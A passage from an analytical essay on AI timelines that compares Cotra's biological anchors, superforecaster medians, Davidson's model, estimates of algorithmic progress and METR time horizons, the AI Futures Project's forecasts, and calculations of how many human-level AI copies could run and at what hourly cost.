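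A reader on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's site, doubts that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have changed the forecast. He suspects that social pressure had largely settled the answer, and that if the estimate had been faster, another input would have been adjusted to keep the date respectable. Another commenter replied that Cotra had only one usable study, so she had little freedom to adjust the rate of algorithmic progress. The first reader pointed out that her 2022 update brought the date forward through several other changes, none of which was simply a faster rate for algorithms. The update does show that other inputs could be adjusted to change the date, but it isn't evidence that anyone adjusted them to protect a conclusion, and that suspicion is very hard to test.

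### What the tournament forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, included questions about three of the same quantities. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one. Hadshar converted their median forecasts into rates for use in Cotra's model. The last column gives the measurements above in the same form.

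| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | about 9 months |
| Computation required halves every | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years | 7 to 9 months |

Cotra came closer on the price of computation and on spending, and the superforecasters came closer on algorithms. So far, all three have changed faster than Cotra or the superforecasters predicted. But the forecasts of price and spending run to 2050 or beyond, and a few years of rapid change could still be followed by slower change.

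The comparison is also unfair in places. The tournament asked about the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which she put at a factor of two or three. The tournament's question about algorithms covered only image recognition, where Cotra expected faster progress.

The spending forecasts missed in both directions. The superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but Hadshar reports that Epoch AI's estimate had already passed that figure by 2023. A comment under Crox's post cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Compared with that estimate, Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high by a factor of 2.5, and the superforecasters' forecast for 2024 was too low by a factor of eleven.

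Many of the superforecasters started from current costs, which some believed had been stable at around $10 million for years, and applied a modest multiplier. Cotra instead started from what a company could afford if it thought the result was worth having, and worked backwards. Her approach suits a period when an industry has just discovered that larger projects are profitable.

Spending was also the input that affected the result most. With the superforecasters' medians, Cotra's model gives a median date of around 2090. The superforecasters themselves said they expected transformative AI even later.

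### Davidson's model with new numbers

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers. That leaves out half of what Crox did, because he also lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. His post gives the effect of each change:

| Change to the online model | AI could automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | late 2034 |
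| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios in a spreadsheet: an aggressive one ending in 2026, a central one ending in 2027 or 2028, and a conservative one ending in 2035. The figure of 2030 is their average. He assumed that current growth would continue in the aggressive scenario but slow in the other two, because a few more years at the current pace would mean spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for one generation of models.

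Using the measured growth rates makes the forecast about five or six years earlier, and using the lower requirement has a larger effect. To derive that requirement, Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that they had used about 10^27 effective FLOP by 2022 standards. Davidson's central guess was that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. Starting at 2.5% leaves a little over five, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP.

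Crox concedes that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence. In his conservative scenario he uses 1%, widens the gap to eight orders of magnitude, and gets about 10^35. His method has an advantage over the anchors because it starts from what AI can do and later events can contradict it. His central scenario has AI automating at least 20% of research tasks by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies 21% to 50%, so that scenario is roughly on course. The aggressive scenario has AI doing everything by the same date, which is very hard to reconcile with Hong's finding that the leading models still fall short of an ordinary employee.

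Crox made another choice that has little effect on the forecast date but could have a large effect on what happens afterward. Davidson's model calculates software progress from research inputs, so Crox couldn't enter the measured rate of three times a year directly. He kept Davidson's returns to research, r, at 1.25 and raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4 times a year, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3. He could instead have kept input growth near the original 19% and raised r to about 6. That would also match the measured progress, but progress would then accelerate far more sharply once AI does all the research. Determining which setting is right requires separate data on how much research went in.

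### How fast are algorithms improving now?

The estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year was only one of several. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three sources with estimates between threefold and fourfold a year. Other recent work gives higher estimates and much wider ranges.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a common scale of capability, using their results on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that:

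C = k × log(F) + b

- C is a model's capability, and F is the computation that went into training it.
- k is how much capability rises with more computation while the method stays the same.
- b is the quality of the method, including the data.

The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's LLaMA models. These families were used because Meta trained the models in each one in the same way at different sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

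Because k is in an exponent, small differences in it change the estimated yearly gain a lot. The LLaMA 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly gain, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the second result but found no good reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

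*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, uses a more direct method. It takes a series of scores on a general index, finds the least computation any model had needed to reach each one, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests that neither summary deserves much trust. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

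These figures measure the computation needed to match a known capability, but a forecast of human-level AI depends on how much is needed to reach a new one. Once a large model exists, developers can train a small one on its output, a technique called distillation, and the small model then reaches a known capability with very little computation. Commenters on MIRI's full post add that developers increasingly train models to do well on the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift part of the computation from training to running. One of these critics still predicted that the record for one score would fall by a factor of nearly 13 in a year, so the dispute is more about how to interpret the figure than about its size.

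Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and puts algorithmic progress at about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It describes this figure as a guess that might change from day to day. The next table holds growth in physical computation at 3.6 times a year and changes only the algorithmic rate.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Where the figure comes from | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Crossing, counted from 2020 |
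|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | Low end for Ho and colleagues | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 3 | Crox's audit | 11.6 | 2032 |
| 6 | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 9.0 | 2029 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 7.7 | 2028 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 6.8 | 2027 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 5.1 | 2025 |

The range that Ho and colleagues report runs from 2042 to a date that has already passed. Most of the change in the date comes from differences among the slower rates. Going from no gain to 3 times a year moves the date ten years earlier, while going from 16 to 60 times a year moves it less than two years earlier.

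The table also leaves out Cotra's ceilings, which an auditor who changes the rates has to reconsider too. She let better algorithms cut the medium-horizon requirement by at most a factor of a thousand. If algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year, they would reach that limit in 2026, and at a factor of 10 they would have reached it in 2023. Growth in computation would have to cover the other nine of the twelve orders of magnitude. At a factor of 3.6 a year that takes 16.2 years, so the crossing would come in about 2036, compared with about 2032 if algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year with no ceiling. Cotra set these limits when she expected slow progress, and no measurement since then shows where they really are.

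Multiplying the two growth rates may also be a mistake. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, far below the size of modern training runs. If the pattern holds at larger sizes, some of the measured progress comes from scaling up a few old ideas, and it would slow down if budgets grew more slowly. Better data probably explains much of the remaining progress, and its gains may depend less on scale.

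### The requirement is still a guess

None of these measurements bears directly on how much computation human-level AI needs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model and GATE both took their training requirement from the biological anchors method. An audit that corrects the growth rates but keeps this requirement tests only half of the forecast. Many informed people now expect human-level AI around 2030, but their opinion doesn't confirm a forecast that gives that date.

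The growth rates provide some indirect evidence about how much compute transformative AI requires, because AI companies have already used a great deal of effective compute without producing it. If the effective compute of the largest training run grows 10.7 times a year from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, it reaches about 10^29 by 2026. That exceeds the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28, so the anchor deserves less weight than the 5% Cotra gave it. If algorithms have improved by 10 times a year instead of 3, the largest run has reached about 2 × 10^32, which also exceeds the short-horizon anchor's median of 10^31.

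Anyone who adopts a faster rate should therefore also assign more probability to higher requirements, which offsets part of the time saved. But a faster rate also shortens the delay caused by underestimating the requirement. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than assumed, the delay is more than five years when effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, about three years when it grows 10.7-fold, and two years when it grows 36-fold.

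## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can do, rather than guessing the training requirement from brains. They score successive models on one scale, fit a trend to the scores, and choose the score that would count as human-level. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the best scale available for this is METR's time horizon. It measures the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take.

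### How METR measures a time horizon

The current version of the test, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR measures a model in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If it has no usable time for a task, someone with relevant expertise estimates one.
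2. The model attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which simplifies to:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

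- p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the 50% time horizon.
- β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Setting p to 80% gives an 80% time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is a little over an hour. A β of about 0.6 reproduces both figures. With that value, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% chance of completing a task that takes a person five minutes and a 33% chance of completing one that takes a person forty hours.

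The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
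| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

These values date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January values aren't strictly comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the recent speed comes from the choice of tasks. With the previous set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

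### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. To locate a 50% horizon precisely, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails, and few of its tasks are that hard for the best models.

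The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. People have completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, and METR's estimates for the rest could easily be off by a factor of three or four. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

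Near the upper limit of what the test can measure, the result depends heavily on a few tasks and on the shape of the curve. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public problems about optimising code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. METR also tried altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, because the curve became steeper once the failures on easy tasks were removed.

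METR finds that most reasonable changes to the method lower recent 50% horizons and many raise the 80% horizons, but the results usually stay within the published intervals. It considers task selection a larger source of error than the analysis.

### Four dates from one trend

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, then:

Date reached = starting date + doubling time × log2(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

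The next table assumes a task length of 12 hours in February 2026 and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours and a month as 167. It uses METR's doubling time of 89 days and a slower one of four months.

| Required 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 |
| One year of work | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 |

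The earliest and latest dates are eighteen months apart. Getting the starting value wrong by a factor of two moves each date by just one doubling time. The choice of trend matters much more. With the 196-day doubling time for the whole period since 2019, AI reaches a year of work in January 2030.

There is good reason to expect slower growth than in 2024 and 2025. In those years companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) argues that the pace will probably drop in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computation and can no longer grow faster than the total budget. Kokotajlo made the same argument in December 2025. METR's tasks can't show whether growth slows, because both trends in the table pass 30 hours by July 2026 and METR has no tasks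 longer than that.

### Reliability and untidy work

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a twelfth of the 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success delays every date in the table by ten to fourteen months. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

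On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate is therefore an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. An employer who knew which tasks the AI always completed could hand those over completely. Otherwise someone has to check all the work, and that person's wages add to the cost of each hour the AI works.

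A harder problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and a computer can grade them. METR times people who are new to the project, so a task it rates at two hours may take an experienced employee much less. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. In an earlier comparison, it found that horizons in other fields grew exponentially at similar rates, but from different starting levels. If the horizon for a job is a hundred times shorter than for software and grows just as fast, that job lags software by 6.6 doublings, or about 1.6 to 2.2 years. The lag would be much longer if progress on real work is also slower, as Naam argues.

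The differences can also make AI look more capable than METR's figures imply. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Forecasters therefore can't infer much from a single horizon about when AI could do nearly all cognitive work unless they also specify the tasks.

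### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project use the time horizon in a larger model of AI research. Their first milestone is an automated coder (AC), which can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. They later described this milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

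They estimate the date of an AC as follows:

1. They choose the 80% time horizon that an AC would need. Kokotajlo's median in December 2025 was three years of work.
2. They estimate how the horizon grows with effective compute, using its present doubling time and a guess about whether later doublings get easier.
3. This gives the effective compute at which AI reaches the required horizon.
4. They project effective compute from the supply of chips, the number of researchers and AI's own contribution to research. Growth may slow as money, energy or recruits run short.
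5. They repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which produces a range of dates.

Forecasts based on task length extrapolate from test results instead of using the anchors in Cotra's and Davidson's models. They still depend on many values that the forecasters describe as intuitive guesses.

The guess in step 2 has a large effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months in total, so a trend that starts in February 2026 reaches infinity in June 2029.

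The measurements provide little support for this. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. With an exponential trend and his other December settings unchanged, Kokotajlo's date for an AC moved five years later, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time as well, it moved back to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the setting that controls this curve can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative to the AI Futures Model has eight parameters instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons.

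### From automated coding to expert-level AI

An AC can write the code for experiments, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. In the model, this skill is called research taste. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes human AI researchers unnecessary. How soon that happens depends on how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of computation for experiments slows research.

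After that, AI improves its own research ability. With Lifland's median settings, better research taste alone isn't enough to keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. More chips can keep progress going in either case.

The milestone closest to human-level AI is top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. More precisely, a large technology company with three months to prepare could use it to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to fill any 10% of those jobs at once using half the country's AI computation. That is probably more than a million jobs, so a TED-AI would pass the quantity test for mass production. But the definition doesn't limit cost, and an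 AI that needed that much hardware might cost far more than the people it replaced.

The forecasters call their conversion from skill at AI research to skill at everything else very rough. This makes the TED-AI date less certain than the AC date, even though TED-AI is the milestone that matters for most jobs.

### How the medians moved

The two forecasters adjust the model's results to allow for what it leaves out. In December 2025 the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for an AC. He moved the median to mid-2032, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085, because of possible mistakes and shortages of data. He moved his TED-AI forecast earlier because the model doesn't include AI's effect on chip production and the rest of the economy.

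The next table draws on the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The April 2025 entries in the AC columns are for a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. The last two TED-AI dates come from subtracting the "about 1.5 years" by which both medians moved.

| Forecast made | AC, Kokotajlo | AC, Lifland | TED-AI, Kokotajlo | TED-AI, Lifland |
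|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | late 2029 | 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The forecast dates moved later in December more because of corrections to the model than because of new evidence. With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI contributes less to research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored that software gets harder to improve, and it also contained a bug.

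New evidence had more influence in April. After METR published new measurements, both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required for an AC from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. It may also count the same evidence twice, since Opus 4.6 both raised the measured trend and led him to lower the target.

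Kokotajlo had already asked in December whether an 80% horizon of one month might be enough, or whether an AC would need one of 100 years. Those targets are about ten doublings apart, which would take 2.5 to 3.4 years at the two rates used above. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland explains that Kokotajlo expects an AC to improve so quickly that the tasks it has to do always stay within its horizon. Lifland doesn't feel he fully understands that argument, and he thinks intuition is the largest source of the difference in their overall judgement about coding.

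### Other ways to date an automated coder

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that no one knows what horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. It added two other measures, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. It now gives uplift the most weight in its forecasts.

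The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the level for an AC at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, the AC would arrive in May 2028.

This result depends on the starting value for AI uplift, and estimates of that vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April. The date moves to May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2 and to September 2027 with 4.

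One reader of the update raised the more basic objection that uplift describes people working with AI, while an AC has to work without people. If AI contributes nothing to some essential part of the job, a company still needs people to do that part, however much AI speeds up the rest.

All three measures gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The measures are not fully independent, however, because each forecaster chose the settings for all three. The group admits that its existing views may have unconsciously influenced these choices, although it tried not to look at the results while making them.

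The August medians were slightly earlier than April's. In a comment on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader put Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI less than two and a half years away, which would be early 2029 at the latest. The reader also noted that Kokotajlo and Lifland were no closer to agreement, which Lifland called somewhat concerning. Brendan Halstead, who joined the published forecasts in August, gave an AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these dates now assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, so they would be later if governments or companies slowed it down.

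### Grading AI 2027

The group published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, in April 2025. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The group had never confidently predicted 2027, though several newspapers later reported that it had postponed such a prediction.

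The forecasters grade the scenario by comparing measurable quantities with the values it gave for the same date, then estimating how fast progress is relative to the scenario. Early in 2026, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, they estimated 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included. The two grades aren't fully comparable because the forecasters dropped some older predictions and changed how they estimated AI's effect on research.

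They think the chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was fairly accurate. The scenario also put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and they now estimate a gap of seven months. The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate. China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects into a national effort, and AI companies haven't reached the level of security the scenario described. The largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, which has little bearing on when the technology arrives.

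At 75% of the scenario's pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast earlier by one month because of the 75% figure. Such a small adjustment seems right, because the part of the scenario that the group can grade so far describes fairly ordinary progress, while the later dates depend on AI speeding up research far more than anyone has yet measured.

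## Estimating how many copies could run, and at what cost

Under the working standard, mass production requires a million copies running at once, each costing no more per hour than the person who would otherwise do the job. The date of the first human-level system doesn't determine when that many could run, but many researchers expect it to be almost immediately afterward, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy.

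The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) rely on this in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* when they discuss AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. They argue that developers could mass-produce such systems soon after creating them, and would profit from doing so because every copy would provide cheap labour. They expect the same of emulated brains, which are just as easy to copy. If a developer released the model openly instead of selling its services, copies could still multiply, though in a different way.

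### From one training run to many copies

A developer that has just finished a training run still has the computers. The number of copies they can run at once is:

Copies = training FLOP ÷ (training time in seconds × running FLOP/s per copy)

Dividing the training FLOP by the training time gives the computers' average speed in FLOP per second. Dividing that speed by the FLOP per second needed to run one copy gives the number of copies those computers could run at once.

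Suppose training takes 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The computers used for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 200 times PaLM's, could then run about 58,000 copies. Those used for a run of 10^30 FLOP could run about 116 million. Reaching the threshold of a million copies would take a run of 8.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If the largest runs start at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and keep growing four- or fivefold a year, they will reach that size in about two years.

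The formula uses the number of physical operations in the training run, not effective compute. Cotra's medium-horizon requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and using that number gives an absurd 3.5 trillion copies. In the hand calculation for that anchor, the run becomes affordable in 2044, when better algorithms have cut it to about 3 × 10^31 physical FLOP. With Cotra's own assumption of 10^16 FLOP/s per copy, the computers used for that training run could run 350 million copies.

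Karnofsky did a similar calculation in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed that transformative AI arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 FLOP to train and needs 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The computation used in training could therefore run the AI for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. He describes this as several hundred million copies working for a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He expects the number to keep growing, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to use it more efficiently.

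Karnofsky's figure measures total work, not the number of copies running at once. If training took 100 days, the same computers could run 1.2 billion copies at once, but only 116 million if each copy needed Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, and 12 million if each needed Cotra's 10^16. Karnofsky chose his inputs to fit an early arrival, and he thinks Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies because the training run would also be larger.

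Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects something similar much sooner. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that a developer could use its training resources to run millions of instances, which matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each would take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software might slow it down. On work that involves no waiting, a million copies at ten times human speed could do as much as ten million at human speed.

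An early arrival of human-level AI would also limit the number of copies. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* points out that short timelines leave less time for chips to improve and for companies to build more of them, and expects "millions or at best tens of millions" of copies in that case. Forecasters who expect human-level AI by 2030 therefore shouldn't use a population estimate that assumes it arrives in 2045.

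The formula gives large numbers partly because AI learns inefficiently. Training FLOP divided by running FLOP/s is, very roughly, the number of seconds of experience the model had. Dividing that by the number of seconds training took gives the approximate number of copies. If a system could learn everything it needed from about a billion seconds of experience, as much as a person has by the age of 32, training it at the brain's speed would take only 10^24 FLOP. After 100 days of training, the same computers could run just 116 copies. Nobody knows how to train a model that efficiently, but such a breakthrough would bring human-level AI sooner and weaken the case for expecting millions of copies on the first day.

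### What one copy needs

Published figures for the compute needed to run one copy differ by more than eight orders of magnitude. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a Rethink Priorities report, provides a benchmark at the low end. It counts a model processing 100 tokens as equivalent to a mind running for one second. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so Meta's Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters needs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. By the same rule, a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, although the report gives ten times that.

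At the high end, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure.

Estimates of the compute needed to run a system and to train it have to be consistent. At 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP covers only 19 days of running. The system would have to learn every job from less than three weeks of experience, so anyone who assumes that running it takes this much compute should also assume a far larger training run, and usually a later date.

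A model that thinks for longer costs more to run, even if it is no larger. Shiller's figure of 100 tokens a second partly allows for this, since a person reads only three or four words a second. But a system that makes ten attempts at every task and keeps the best finishes a tenth as much work on the same computers, so ten running copies count as one human-equivalent.

Developers can also train a smaller model and give it more time to think, but this reduces the number of copies they can run. In the OpenAI result that Davidson cites, choosing the best of 100 solutions to a mathematics problem helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Suppose the larger model takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^15 FLOP/s to run. If data grows in proportion to model size, the smaller model takes about 900 times less computation to train, or 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Each of its attempts uses a thirtieth as much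 computation, so 100 attempts use 3.3 times as much as one attempt by the larger model. A developer could match the larger model this way, but the computers used for the smaller training run could supply only 39,000 human-equivalents instead of 116 million.

This is an extreme case, and it works only where someone or something can recognise the best answer. Still, it describes a likely route to the first human-level system, with less training and a great deal of computation for every task. Such a system would arrive earlier but pass the number test later.

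### What an hour of work costs

For the cost test, the table uses a computation price of about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, which is Cotra's projection for 2025 corrected for her low starting value. The table also assumes 100 days of training.

| FLOP/s per human-equivalent | Basis | Copies after a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run | Copies after a 10^30 FLOP run | Computation per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
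| 1.4 × 10^12 | Small language model, from Shiller | 41 million | 83 billion | $0.001 |
| 10^14 | Karnofsky | 580,000 | 1.2 billion | $0.09 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's estimate for the brain | 58,000 | 116 million | $0.90 |
| 10^16 | Cotra's transformative model | 5,800 | 12 million | $9 |
| 10^17 | Cotra's model making ten attempts | 580 | 1.2 million | $90 |
| 3 × 10^20 | Brain, from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Less than one | 390 | $270,000 |

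At these prices, $25 an hour pays for about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A system that needs no more computation than Cotra assumed passes the cost test for nearly any job in a rich country. If it makes ten attempts at each task, it costs more than most workers but less than many lawyers.

A rough estimate based on existing models is near the cheaper end. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, calculates that one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, can do an hour of expert work in half an hour. According to Shiller's figures, an H100 performs at most 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at the usual precision, so matching the expert's pace would take 10^15 FLOP/s or less, in line with Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The agreement is probably a coincidence. Milkweed's estimate covers only tasks that models already solve, and leaves out the wages of anyone who has to check the results.

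AI already passes the number test on tasks of that kind. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI's computers could run tens of millions of digital workers, though these could handle only a limited range of work. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, calls it speculative. It is much higher than the table's 58,000 at 10^15 FLOP/s because it covers all the computing power OpenAI could use to run models and is based on what its models need for tasks they can do. These workers are numerous and cheap enough to count as mass-produced human-level AI, but their abilities are too limited.

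The cost of a given level of AI performance has also been falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 study, *The plunging price of thought*, which tracked this cost on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 it has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to a human-level system that cost $1,000 an hour, the price would be $77 an hour after a year and $50 after 14 months.

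That pace is probably too fast for a system that has to do every job. A cheap model can match an expensive one on a benchmark and still be worse at work the benchmark doesn't cover, so fully replacing the expensive one would take longer. Even at a third of that pace on a logarithmic scale, the fall from $1,000 to $50 would take three and a half years. An affordable human-level system is therefore more likely to follow the first one by a few years than by a few decades, unless the first needs about as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume.

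Scarcity could keep the price of using an AI system well above the cost of the computation. If only 100,000 copies can run, a system that costs a dollar an hour to run could sell for several hundred dollars an hour.

### Chips, memory and electricity

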